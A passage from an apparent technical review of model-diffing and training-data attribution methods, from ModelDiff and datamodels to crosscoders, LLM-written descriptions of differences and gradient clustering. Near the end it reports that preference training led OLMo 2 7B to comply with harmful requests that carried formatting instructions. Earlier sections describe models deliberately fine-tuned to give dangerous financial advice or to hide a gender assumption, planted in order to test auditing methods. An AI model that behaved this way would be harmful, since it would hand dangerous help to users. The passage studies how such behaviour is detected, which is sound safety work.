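Shah and colleagues plotted each direction's two explained variances against each other, which is better than looking only at their difference. In all three of their comparisons, the top 100 components of one algorithm's residuals explained a larger share of the variation in that algorithm's embeddings than in the other's. Residual analysis therefore found directions with a gap of the right sign on real data, but Shah and colleagues did not compare the sizes of these gaps with the largest possible ones.

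### What has to match

The subtraction in the third step only makes sense if coordinate j refers to the same training example for both algorithms. If one algorithm uses additional data, we can include all of it in every training run, treat it as part of that algorithm, and draw random subsets only from the data that both use. This is how ModelDiff handles pre-training. The pre-training images have no coordinates, so we can see how pre-training affects the way the algorithm uses the shared training set, but not which pre-training images caused the change.

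We also have to estimate the embeddings the same way for both algorithms. A lower subsampling fraction brings out larger groups of similar images, so embeddings estimated at 10% for one algorithm and 50% for the other would differ even if the algorithms were the same. Shah and colleagues used 50% throughout. A larger pool for one algorithm would also make its embeddings less noisy, and the LASSO penalty would set fewer of its small weights to zero.

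Using a different attribution method for each algorithm is even riskier. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared methods for language models based on gradients, the model's internal states, or surface similarity between texts. Agreement between the three kinds was low and varied by task, but was stable across models. If we used gradients for one algorithm and internal states for the other, the residuals could mostly reflect the difference between the attribution methods.

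### Comparing an algorithm with itself

Two estimates of the same embedding never agree exactly, so ModelDiff leaves nonzero residuals even when it compares an algorithm with itself. If independent noise makes up a share ν of the squared length of each normalised embedding, two estimates for the same algorithm have an expected cosine similarity of about 1 − ν. The squared length of the residual is then about 1 − (1 − ν)². For ν = 0.2, that is 0.36.

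PCA will still return components from these residuals, and some directions will have a positive gap, so a positive gap alone is not evidence that two algorithms differ. Because every embedding has length 1, ‖Θ₁u‖² and ‖Θ₂u‖² each sum to the number of test examples over any complete set of orthogonal directions. The gaps therefore sum to zero, and some must be positive unless all of them are zero.

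A control needs no new training runs:

1. Divide each algorithm's pool of models into two random halves, and estimate embeddings from each half.
2. Run ModelDiff on the two halves of A₁'s pool, and do the same for A₂. Record the lengths of the residuals and the gaps of the leading components.
3. Run ModelDiff on one half of A₁'s pool and one half of A₂'s.
4. Keep a component only if its gap is clearly larger than those in the self-comparisons, and check that it still has a large gap in the two halves that played no part in finding it.

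Comparing half with half matters because embeddings from smaller pools are noisier, so a comparison of the full pools of A₁ and A₂ would have less noise than its control.

The self-comparisons also let us estimate how similar the two algorithms would look without noise. Let c₁₁ and c₂₂ be the cosine similarities between the halves of each pool for some test example, and c₁₂ the similarity between a half of one pool and a half of the other. If the noise in each half is independent, the similarity of the true embeddings is roughly

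c₁₂ / √(c₁₁c₂₂).

Suppose the 0.64 in the three-image example came from real estimates, and each algorithm had a similarity of 0.8 with itself. The corrected value would then be 0.8, and the true residual would have a squared length of 0.36 instead of 0.59. If each self-similarity were only 0.64, the corrected value would be 1 and there would be no evidence of a difference. The correction is approximate because the LASSO penalty pushes both halves' estimates towards zero in similar ways, and these shared errors do not average out.

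Shah and colleagues do not report a self-comparison of this kind. The closest is their check of pool sizes on Waterbirds, where an average cosine similarity above 0.9 implies an average squared residual below 0.19. That is fairly small, but the pools for CIFAR-10 and Living17 had far fewer networks per training image, so noise could produce much larger residuals there.

The final test on changed inputs offers some protection against mistaking noise for a real difference, because a feature that someone only imagines in a component's images should not shift one algorithm's predictions more than the other's. But people may try several features before one works, and a small difference can turn up by chance. Running the self-comparison first also saves the effort of interpreting meaningless components.

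### Differences in strength that normalisation hides

Normalisation discards the size of an effect, so the residual is zero whenever two algorithms rely on the same training images in the same proportions, even if one relies on them ten times as strongly.

Normalisation also affects how to read the gap, because the proposition assumes datamodels that predict the actual outputs, and normalised ones do not. For example, suppose A₁'s original embedding has length 10 and A₂'s has length 2, and the normalised embeddings have dot products of 0.3 and 0.6 with some direction u. The gap is 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27, so A₂ appears to respond more. But in the original units the dot products are 3 and 1.2, so A₁'s output would change more.

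Leaving out normalisation doesn't fully solve the problem, because the two algorithms' margins have no common scale. A compromise is to divide all of an algorithm's embeddings by the same number, such as their average length. This removes the overall scale but keeps the relative lengths, so a few test examples with very long embeddings could still dominate the components.

We can also compare strength separately. For each algorithm, we divide the length of a test example's embedding by the average length, then compare the two ratios. If the ratio is 3 under A₁ and 0.5 under A₂, the prediction depends unusually strongly on the training data only under A₁, even if the residual is close to zero. Noise also adds to these lengths, so we should first make the same comparison between the two halves of one pool.

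## What ModelDiff found, and how it compares with other ways to contrast models

Shah and colleagues used ModelDiff to compare image classifiers trained with and without data augmentation, with and without pre-training, and with two optimizer settings. Each comparison ended with the test on altered images. The effects below are percentage-point changes in the predicted probability of one label, averaged over all test images and 500 models per algorithm.

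### Data augmentation, spider webs and polka dots

For the first comparison, Shah and colleagues trained 120,000 ResNet-18 networks per algorithm on Living17, a dataset of animal photographs. The algorithm with standard augmentation (random crops and horizontal flips) reached 89% accuracy, and the one without augmentation reached 82%.

The second principal component of the residual datamodels led to a group of spider photographs. Unlike random spider photographs from the same dataset, they all had a web in the background. Blending a web pattern into the test images at 30% opacity raised the probability of "spider" by 11 points for models trained with augmentation and by 1 point for models trained without it. The fifth component led to salamanders with yellow and black spots. Yellow polka dots at 30% opacity raised the probability of "salamander" by 14 points with augmentation and 2 points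 without it.

Shah and colleagues also varied the minimum size of the random crops used in the augmentation. As they lowered it from 100% of the photograph to the default of 8%, the models became more sensitive to both patterns. This is better evidence than a single contrast because the effect grows with its supposed cause. A likely reason for the effect is that a small crop of a spider photograph may show only the web but still has the label "spider", so the network learns to give that answer for a web alone.

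### Pre-training, yellow birds and human faces

The second comparison used the Waterbirds dataset and 50,000 ResNet-50 networks per algorithm. One algorithm fine-tuned all the parameters of networks pre-trained on ImageNet and reached 89.1% accuracy. The other trained networks from scratch and reached 63.6%.

One group consisted of yellow land birds. Adding a yellow square 40 pixels wide, about 3% of the image area, raised the probability of "land bird" by 12 percentage points for models trained from scratch and lowered it by about 4 points for pre-trained models. Another group consisted of land birds with human faces in the background. Pasting a face into the background raised the probability of "land bird" by up to 4 points for pre-trained models and hardly changed it for models trained from scratch. Pre-training removed one spurious feature and introduced another. Both changes had similar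 effects on pre-trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks, so the result does not depend on one network size.

However, the models trained from scratch were very poor classifiers. Always answering "land bird" would have been more accurate, since about 78% of the Waterbirds test images show land birds. The reliance on yellow may have more to do with how little these models had learned than with what pre-training changes in a competent network.

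### Optimizer settings, black-and-white patches and rectangles

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates a network using a small random batch of training examples, which makes each step noisy. A higher learning rate (larger steps) and a smaller batch both increase the noise. For the third comparison, Shah and colleagues trained 50,000 ResNet-9 networks per algorithm on CIFAR-10. The high-noise algorithm used an initial learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images, and reached 93.3% accuracy. The low-noise algorithm used a learning rate of 0.02 and batches of 1,024, and reached 89.5%.

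The first component led to dogs with two-coloured coats, but the shared feature wasn't obvious in such small images, so Shah and colleagues looked for the training images whose influence on this group differed most between the algorithms. These included black-and-white objects from other classes, which influenced the group only with low noise. A 6-pixel black-and-white patch, loosely resembling a dog's nose, raised the probability of "dog" by 14 points with low noise and 9 points with high noise. The second component led to trucks seen from the front. An 8-pixel patch with two high-contrast rectangles raised the probability of "truck" by 7 points with low noise and 2 points with high noise.

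The algorithms differed in their learning-rate schedules as well as in batch size. The high-noise algorithm halved its learning rate every 20 passes through the data, while the low-noise algorithm kept its rate fixed. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the initial noise or the schedule was responsible.

### How convincing the six features are

All six changes affected the two sets of models differently, in the expected direction, and stronger changes produced wider gaps. The results are averaged over 500 models, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the gaps.

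The exact sizes are less certain. For the spider web, Shah and colleagues give 11 points in the text, 13 in a figure caption and 15 in the introduction. For the black-and-white patch, the caption gives 11 points against 8 instead of 14 against 9. The figures cover several intensities, which may explain the differences. The optimizer comparison has a more serious inconsistency. One appendix caption describes the high-noise models as more sensitive to both patches across all classes, but the text beside it describes the low-noise models as more sensitive.

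The black-and-white patch hardly qualifies as a distinguishing change, which by definition has a large effect on one algorithm and almost none on the other. The patch strongly affects both algorithms, by 14 points and 9 points.

Differences in confidence could also produce some of the gaps. Suppose a web pattern adds 2 to the "spider" logit in two models. If the first model gives "spider" a probability of 5% without the pattern, the pattern raises it to 28%. If the second gives it 0.1%, the pattern raises it to only 0.7%. The first model then looks far more dependent on webs, even though the logits changed equally. The algorithms in each comparison differed in accuracy, so they may well have differed in confidence too. Reporting the change in log-odds alongside the change in probability would help to separate differences in confidence from differences in reliance on the pattern.

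This objection applies least to the Waterbirds result. Yellow squares mainly affected the models trained from scratch, and faces mainly affected the pre-trained ones, so a general difference in confidence can't explain both effects. In the other two comparisons, both features affected the same algorithm more.

Shah and colleagues also chose which components to pursue. They displayed the first four or five in each comparison but did not report how many candidate features they tested, so we can't estimate how often a group that looks meaningful leads to a feature that passes the test.

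To measure this, we could mix groups from a real comparison with groups from comparing an algorithm with itself, and ask people who don't know which are which to name a feature for each group. Testing each named feature on altered images would show how much more often features from the real comparison lead to a difference between the algorithms.

We could test whether ModelDiff misses differences between algorithms by planting one. For example, we could put a small mark in the top left corner of some training images of one class. One algorithm's augmentation would always cover that corner, and the other's would always cover the top right corner. Both algorithms would use the same training set, but only the second could learn the mark. ModelDiff should return a direction with large weights on the marked images. Making the mark fainter or rarer would show how small a difference ModelDiff can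 detect, which a successful case study cannot establish.

### Whether differing predictions explain the groups

We could find the photographs on which two algorithms disagree by comparing their predictions, without datamodels. Shah and colleagues checked whether ModelDiff's directions came from such disagreements. They took each algorithm's most common prediction for each test image over many runs and removed the images on which these predictions differed. Then they ran ModelDiff again and compared the new directions with the old ones.

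| Comparison | Feature | Cosine similarity of old and new directions |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Spider web | 0.999 |
| Augmentation | Polka dots | 0.998 |
| Pre-training | Yellow | 0.977 |
| Pre-training | Human face | 0.740 |
| SGD noise | Black-and-white texture | 0.998 |
| SGD noise | Rectangles | 0.999 |

The directions remained, and the groups they led to still had the same features. ModelDiff can therefore find differences in how two algorithms use the training data even where their models make the same predictions.

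The values near 1 are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test probably removed few images. If the most common predictions on CIFAR-10 are about as accurate as those of single networks, the error rates are 6.7% and 10.5%, and the algorithms can disagree on at most about 17% of the images. A principal component seldom changes much when more than four fifths of the data stay the same. On Waterbirds, the same reasoning implies that the algorithms disagree on at least a quarter of the images, and the directions changed most there. A similarity of 0.740 corresponds to an angle of 42 degrees, so the face direction depended partly on images that the two algorithms classified differently.

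Two algorithms can also give the same answer with very different confidence, so a stricter test would keep only the images on which their average margins are similar after adjusting for scale.

### Naming a feature with CLIP

Shah and colleagues tried their CLIP-based naming method on the two Waterbirds features. The method picks words that match a group's images much better than they match the dataset as a whole. Suppose "bird" has an average similarity of 0.28 to the group and 0.27 to the dataset, while "yellow" has 0.25 and 0.19. The method would rank "yellow" higher because its difference is 0.06, compared with 0.01 for "bird", even though "bird" is more similar to the group.

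The words for the yellow group were easy to interpret. Those for the group with faces included "faces", "florists" and "counselors". Counselors would not be a sensible feature to test in a bird classifier, but the words together suggest photographs of people, so a person still has to interpret the result.

This demonstration used two features that Shah and colleagues had already named, so it does not show that CLIP would have led them to the right names. Single words also describe some features poorly, such as two rectangles in a particular arrangement. Comparing the group with other images of its own class, as Shah and colleagues did by eye, would keep the class name off the list.

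### A single score for two algorithms

ModelDiff looks for specific differences, but datamodels can also measure overall similarity. For each test example, we take the cosine similarity between its embeddings under the two algorithms. The average over n test examples is

s = (1/n) Σ_x (θ₁,ₓ · θ₂,ₓ) / (‖θ₁,ₓ‖ ‖θ₂,ₓ‖).

A score near 1 means that the algorithms rely on the same training examples in similar proportions.

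Shah and colleagues applied this measure to several algorithms and found, in two comparisons, that how networks were trained affected their similarity more than their size did. On Waterbirds, ResNet-50 networks pre-trained on ImageNet were more similar to pre-trained ResNet-18 networks than to ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch or pre-trained on synthetic images. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with high SGD noise were more similar to narrower networks trained with high noise than to networks of the same width trained with low noise.

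The average doesn't show how similarity varies across test examples. It is 0.5 if half of the examples have a similarity of 1 and the other half have 0, but also if every example has a similarity of 0.5. The first pattern would be a good reason to look for a distinguishing group, so Shah and colleagues plotted the whole distribution. Noise in the embeddings also lowers the average, so a low value is hard to interpret without comparing it with the similarity between two halves of one algorithm's pool.

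Khaddaj and colleagues later used attribution to make a related comparison between small and large networks. They displayed the most helpful and most harmful training images for individual test images, and judged by eye that these largely overlapped across network sizes.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) counts how many training examples appear at the same end of two language models' influence rankings. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B, two sizes of the same model family, shared 41.5% of their top examples and 49.5% of their bottom ones. Gemma3-4B instead had an unusually large overlap between opposite ends of the rankings. These percentages depend on how many examples count as "top". If the top set were a tenth of the data, two random rankings would share about 10% of their top examples. Overlap also leaves out the middle of the rankings, whereas cosine similarity uses all the weights.

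### What other methods need and return

Most other methods compare two trained models, and some of the differences they find may come from the random seed. The table compares them with the methods based on datamodels.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff | A shared training set and many training runs | Groups of test examples that suggest features | Two algorithms |
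| Average datamodel similarity | The same | One score, or one per test example | Two algorithms |
| Representation similarity (CKA) | Both models' activations on the same inputs | One score | Two trained models |
| Prediction agreement | Both models' answers to the same labelled questions | One score | Two trained models |
| Crosscoder | Both models' activations on a large amount of text | Internal features, shared or specific to one model | Two trained models |
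| Description in words | Both models' outputs and a language model | Sentences describing differences | Two trained models |

We can use the last four to compare algorithms by training several models with each algorithm and keeping the differences that recur. This takes far fewer training runs than ModelDiff, but it doesn't identify which training examples lead to a difference.

### Similarity of internal representations

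Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is one of the most widely used measures of whether two networks represent the same inputs in similar ways. Let X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input and each column centred on zero. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains this as a cosine between two tables of pairwise similarities, one for each network. The score lies between 0 and 1. It does not change if we rotate the activations or multiply them all by the same number, so the networks' coordinates need not match.

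Suppose two networks process four photographs: a cat indoors, a cat outdoors, a dog indoors and a dog outdoors. The first network has a single feature for species, with the values (1, 1, −1, −1). The second has the same feature and another for setting, with the values (1, −1, 1, −1). If X and Y are the two networks' feature matrices, then ‖XᵀY‖² = 16, ‖XᵀX‖ = 4 and ‖YᵀY‖ = 4√2, so CKA is 0.71. This value shows that the representations differ, but not that they differ in setting. It also doesn't show whether the second network uses setting in its predictions, because its output layer might give that feature zero weight.

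Activations unrelated to the task can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives the effect of adding strong random noise to one of two otherwise identical representations. If the original representation has k dimensions and there are P inputs, CKA falls to at most about √(k/P). For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this bound is about 0.1.

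A low score may even be an estimation error. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) reports that a popular estimator can give arbitrarily small values for perfectly aligned representations when we sample only some of the inputs and neurons. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proposes measuring the distance between the two kernels instead of their normalised overlap, and argues that the distance is better behaved. But it is still a single number, so it can't identify a feature like the spider web.

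### Agreement between predictions

Comparing answers requires no access to a model's internals, so it works even for models available only through an online service. But raw agreement is misleading because accurate models agree often by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure from 2020 called error consistency. If c is the share of examples on which both models are right or both are wrong, and a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies, the share expected by chance is

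c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

and error consistency is (c − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

If two models with the CIFAR-10 accuracies of 93.3% and 89.5% made unrelated errors, they would both be right or both be wrong on 84% of the images. If they matched in this way on 92%, their error consistency would be about 0.5, because 92% is about halfway between the 84% expected by chance and perfect agreement.

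Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores confidence. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, corrects both problems by using the probability each model gives to every answer. They found that language models' mistakes had become more similar as the models became more capable.

These scores show whether two models fail on the same examples, but not why. They can also miss differences in how the models reach the same answer, as the disagreement test was meant to show. *Model-diff* (2024), which is unrelated to ModelDiff, compares the likelihoods that two language models assign to inputs instead of comparing their answers. In a toy task, a small and a large network both produced valid number sequences every time, but their negative log-likelihoods differed by up to 0.9 on some sequences.

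### Crosscoders and their artefacts

Since 2024, researchers have also compared language models by looking for features that exist inside only one of them. A crosscoder, introduced by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, learns a shared dictionary of features, called latents, from the activations of both models. For a text x, it approximates the activations of model m as

h_m(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,m + b_m.

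The number f_j(x) is the strength of latent j in the text, and it is the same for both models. The vector d_j,m is the latent's direction in model m, and b_m is a constant. Training keeps most strengths at zero for any given text, so that each latent can stand for a recognisable concept. If a concept exists only in a fine-tuned chat model, its latent doesn't help reconstruct the base model's activations, so the latent's direction in the base model should have length zero.

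Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the reverse does not hold. A latent can have length zero in the base model even though the concept is present there. The original training penalty is proportional to

f_j(x) (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖),

and it causes two artefacts:

- **Complete Shrinkage.** If a concept is weaker in the base model, including it there may improve the reconstruction by less than the penalty it adds. The crosscoder then sets the base direction to zero.
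- **Latent Decoupling.** The crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one latent for the chat model and other latents for the base model. The penalty is the same as for a single shared latent, so training has no reason to prefer the shared one.

To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues scale a supposedly chat-only latent to fit the base model's activations as well as possible, and then do the same for the chat model. A ratio of the two scaling factors near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means the concept is equally present in both. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder produced 3,176 apparently chat-only latents, but most were not specific to the chat model.

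To fix this, they replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active latents in each batch of texts. Most of the chat-only latents were then genuine, including one that responds when a user states something false and several related to refusing requests. But crosscoders still can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. Much of the difference in behaviour was also in the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.

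*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to compare Gemma-2-9b-it with a version trained further on human preferences. By counting latents, it found 151.7% more emphasis on instruction-following and 68.5% less on managing hallucinations. These percentages are only meaningful if the counted latents really differ between the models.

Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some latents for each model because ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared ones. They first tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. Their version recovered more of the 102 than earlier crosscoders, but usually returned more false positives.

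Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. One latent specific to Qwen controlled its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one specific to Llama controlled claims of American exceptionalism. They checked this by strengthening each latent inside its model and observing how the answers changed, much as Shah and colleagues added webs to photographs. Most of the supposedly exclusive latents did not match a meaningful difference in behaviour, so they recommend using the method to find candidates for people to test. When they trained the crosscoder with three random seeds, the Chinese Communist Party latent appeared every time and the American exceptionalism latent twice. They make no claim about whether these features come from deliberate training or from accidents in the data, a kind of question that ModelDiff's training directions can help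 answer.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests its method on deliberately planted differences, which ModelDiff does not do. The method found relevant latents in all ten models fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. In a control with no meaningful difference between the models, no latent stood out, and the most extreme scored 0.492 and 0.506 on a scale where 0.5 means equally present in both models.

### Descriptions in words

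A language model can also compare two models' outputs and describe the differences directly. *VERBA* (2025) does this for simple classifiers by giving a language model sample inputs and both classifiers' predictions and asking it how their decision boundaries differ.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared chat models using 1,000 real user prompts. For each prompt, a language model listed the differences between the two responses. They then clustered the differences and had a language model summarise each cluster as a statement such as "model A uses more tables". They checked the statements on 500 new prompts by measuring frequency (the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appears) and accuracy (how often it appears in the model named in the statement).

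They tested the method on two planted differences. In the first, a model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The method correctly identified that this model gave unethical or dangerous advice, with 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. It also detected that the fine-tuned model's responses were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496.

The second model had learned to assume that the user was female. The method missed this because it compares outputs, and the assumption never appeared in the responses to these prompts. A competing method, which looks for differences by running both models' responses through a third model's internal features, missed it too. Kempf and colleagues point out that access to the two models' own internals might have revealed it.

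The method also found that the newer of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. A direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. These descriptions are easier to understand than a set of photographs with an unknown common feature. But they describe what the models do, whereas ModelDiff can find a dependence on the training data before it changes any answer.

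### Uses of ModelDiff since 2024

The three case studies seem to have no published independent replication. Shah and colleagues' work appeared again as an MIT thesis in May 2025, with the same three comparisons. A 2024 ICLR Blogposts article explained ModelDiff and described the Living17 result, but its new experiment tested only TRAK. TRAK's scores had a limited linear correlation with the true margins of 90 ResNet-9 networks trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. This is a reason to be cautious about using TRAK to run ModelDiff with less computation, although Park and colleagues had recovered similar features that way in one of the original comparisons.

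The clearest new application is Chamdal's 2024 comparison of methods for fine-tuning language models. Since then, "model diffing" has come to mean mainly the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model. This may be partly because ModelDiff requires the training data and repeated retraining, whereas outside researchers can run a crosscoder on any two models with public weights, even if the developers never released the training data.

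## Grouping the training data of language models by gradients and attributions

Fitting datamodels takes thousands of training runs, which few people can afford for a language model. If one fine-tuning run took an hour on a single GPU, 50,000 runs, the number Shah and colleagues used for each learning algorithm on CIFAR-10, would take almost six GPU-years. Pre-training runs would take far more GPU time.

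A language model's output is also harder to summarise as a single number. For an image classifier we can use the correct-class margin, but a language model writes text, and most prompts have many acceptable answers. We can score one fixed response by its log-probability, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. But we often want to explain a behaviour, such as answering in bullet points, which can appear in many different texts.

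### What replaces the fitted weights

Most work on language models therefore describes each training document by its gradient, or by differences in the model's internal activations, and then groups the documents. The reason to use gradients is that after one small step of gradient descent on a document z′, with step size η, the loss on a target z changes by about

−η ∇L(z′) · ∇L(z).

Two documents with nearly the same gradient therefore have nearly the same immediate effect on every target.

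Datamodel weights are directly linked to retraining because a regression fits them to its results. Grouping by gradients loses this link, since a gradient describes one small step from one set of parameters. If 1,000 documents all train a model to use bullet points, their gradients may form a clear group, but leaving out 100 of them might change nothing.

### Gradient Atoms, step by step

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) looks for directions in gradient space that many training documents share. The method does not need a target behaviour, so it can find behaviours that nobody thought to look for.

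1. Compute the gradient g of the training loss for each document.
2. Correct for curvature. EKFAC, an approximation of the curvature matrix, gives eigenvectors Q and eigenvalues λ for each part of the network. Keep the leading eigenvectors and compute ĝ = Qᵀg / √(λ + ε), where ε is a small constant.
3. Scale each corrected gradient to length 1 and run sparse dictionary learning, which approximates it as a combination of a few shared directions, ĝᵢ ≈ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ dⱼ. The directions dⱼ are the atoms.
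4. For each atom, take the 20 documents that use it most and average the cosine similarity between their original gradients. This is the atom's coherence score.
5. Convert the atom back into a change to the model's parameters.

The curvature correction matters because a few steep directions can dominate the gradients. Suppose two documents have the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the eigenvalues are 100 and 1. The cosine similarity is 0.98, so the documents look almost identical. Dividing each component by the square root of its eigenvalue gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. The corrected vectors have the same form as influence embeddings, so their dot products before scaling estimate how much one document influences another.

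Dictionary learning chooses the atoms and coefficients together to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, the same kind of penalty that LASSO applies to datamodel weights. Unlike k-means, it can place a document in several groups, so a bulleted list of sums could have nonzero coefficients on both a "bulleted list" atom and an "arithmetic" atom. Unlike principal components, the atoms do not have to be orthogonal.

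### What the atoms contained

Rosser applied the method to Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned on 5,000 instructions paired with responses. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so each gradient had only 2.2 million entries. The EKFAC step reduced each gradient to 6,800 entries, and the dictionary had 500 atoms.

Of the 500 atoms, 43 had a coherence above 0.1, and five were above 0.5. The most coherent atom, at 0.725, covered short factual questions. The next four scored between 0.614 and 0.672 and covered grammar editing, yes/no questions, simple sums and sorting texts into several categories. The atoms grouped documents by type of task rather than by topic, so questions about science and history could share an atom if they called for the same kind of answer. Some tasks had several atoms. Of the 50 most coherent atoms, three were for grammar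 correction and five were for writing code.

Rosser considers most of the other atoms to be noise or overly broad mixtures. Even a coherence threshold of 0.1 is low. If each gradient consisted of one shared part and a part unique to the document, the shared part would account for only a tenth of the gradient's squared length at that threshold. All the documents may also have something in common, such as the format of a chat response, which would raise the coherence of any set. Scoring random sets of 20 documents would measure this effect.

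The results also depend on the sparsity penalty. At the chosen setting of 0.1, a typical atom was active in about 100 documents. At 0.01, it was active in about 2,500 (half the dataset). At 1.0, no atom was active.

### Steering is not retraining

Rosser tested five of the atoms by adding each one to the model's parameters, or subtracting it, at five strengths. Simple text patterns detected the behaviour in responses to 100 prompts, about 60 of which invited it. The table gives the percentage of responses that showed the behaviour.

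| Atom | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest after steering | Lowest after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39 | 51 | 0 |
| Code | 0.201 | 42 | 58 | 28 |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33 | 94 | 0 |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58 | 59 | 8 |

The increase in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is the most convincing result, because a damaged model would be unlikely to start writing lists. The decreases are weaker evidence, because almost any large change to the parameters can stop a model from producing well-formed answers, and the model did lose coherence at high strengths of the yes/no atom. Changing the parameters by the same amount in random directions would have been a useful control. With 100 prompts, an increase of 5 points could easily be chance, especially since the table shows the best of several strengths.

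Coherence did not predict how well an atom steered the model. The bulleted-list atom had the largest effect of the five but one of the two lowest coherence scores, while the yes/no atom had the highest score and raised its behaviour by only 12 points. Rosser suggests that steering also depends on how strongly the model already tends towards the behaviour. The score may also predict poorly partly because it uses the original gradients, without the curvature correction. In the two-document example, the score would be 0.98 even though the documents count as unrelated after the correction.

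Steering shows that a direction in the parameters can produce a behaviour, but the model may have learned that behaviour in pre-training or from documents other than those behind the atom. To test whether the documents behind the atom are the reason the model has the behaviour, we would have to fine-tune again without them, which is feasible for a dataset of 5,000 short texts.

### Gradient clusters for other purposes

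*GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) clusters training examples by their LoRA gradients, trains a separate adapter on each cluster, and sends each new prompt to one adapter. Across two Llama models and three benchmarks, average accuracy was 4.2 percentage points higher than with an earlier gradient-clustering method and 6.7 points higher than with clusters based on text embeddings. In a separate test on 500 pairs of texts, gradient similarity hardly correlated with embedding similarity.

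The clusters also group texts across the dataset's labels. In a mixture of finance, stories, code and mathematics, one cluster combined programming terms such as "function" and "return" with "price" and "calculate". This agrees with Rosser's finding that gradients group texts by what the model has to do.

In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) aim to make a model try different strategies when it gets several attempts at a problem. They train one model to associate each strategy with a prefix, or train a separate model for each strategy, and divide the attempts equally among the strategies. When two known teacher models had written the training solutions, 256 attempts divided this way matched the success rate of 1,024 ordinary attempts. When the data had no strategy labels, they clustered the training examples by gradient and treated each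 cluster as a strategy, which gained up to 10% on the NuminaMath dataset.

They also tested the clusters against known groups, which the 2022 work on CIFAR-10 did not do. Clustering by gradients identified which of two teachers had written each solution with an F1 score of 98.7% (F1 combines the share of assignments that are correct with the share of each group recovered). The two teachers' writing styles may have been so distinct that word counts would do nearly as well, so the score does not show that gradients are needed.

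*Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a looser match between gradient clusters and task types for programming instructions. With four clusters, 328 of 400 sampled instructions fitted their cluster's main task type. But the researchers chose each cluster's task type after inspecting the samples, which makes a high figure easier to reach than if they had fixed the labels in advance.

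### Clustering differences in activations

Activations take less computation than gradients because they do not require a backward pass through the network. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, first released in February 2026 as *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri use activations to study an unwanted behaviour in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. The behaviour appeared during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the accepted response in each pair over the rejected one. The model refused harmful requests before DPO, but afterwards it complied with many that included a formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words".

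They represent a change in behaviour on a test prompt p, and the lesson in a training pair i, by the vectors

b_p = h(response after DPO) − h(response before DPO)

d_i = h(accepted response) − h(rejected response),

where h is the average activation over a response, always computed with the model from before DPO. The cosine similarity between b_p and d_i takes the place of an attribution weight. A table of these values for many prompts and training pairs has the same layout as an attribution matrix.

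Xiao and Aranguri clustered both the rows and the columns with Ward's method, which starts with each item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the total squared distance from items to their cluster centres. One group of prompts involved changes in formatting, and another involved longer greetings. Two groups contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. In the training pairs matched to one of these groups, the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. The pairs matched to the other group had the reverse preference, so they should have taught the model to refuse.

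Clustering therefore revealed conflicts in the training data, but it could not predict which examples would have the stronger effect on the model. Xiao and Aranguri had also already found the behaviour by looking at prompts with a particular format. The harmful clusters mixed these prompts with ordinary harmful requests, and Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that clustering alone would have identified the role of the formatting instruction.

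### What retraining on changed data showed

To trace the known behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri averaged b_p over 150 prompts that triggered it. They called this average a probe and ranked all 378,000 training pairs by their similarity to it. They then repeated DPO on changed data.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
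| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
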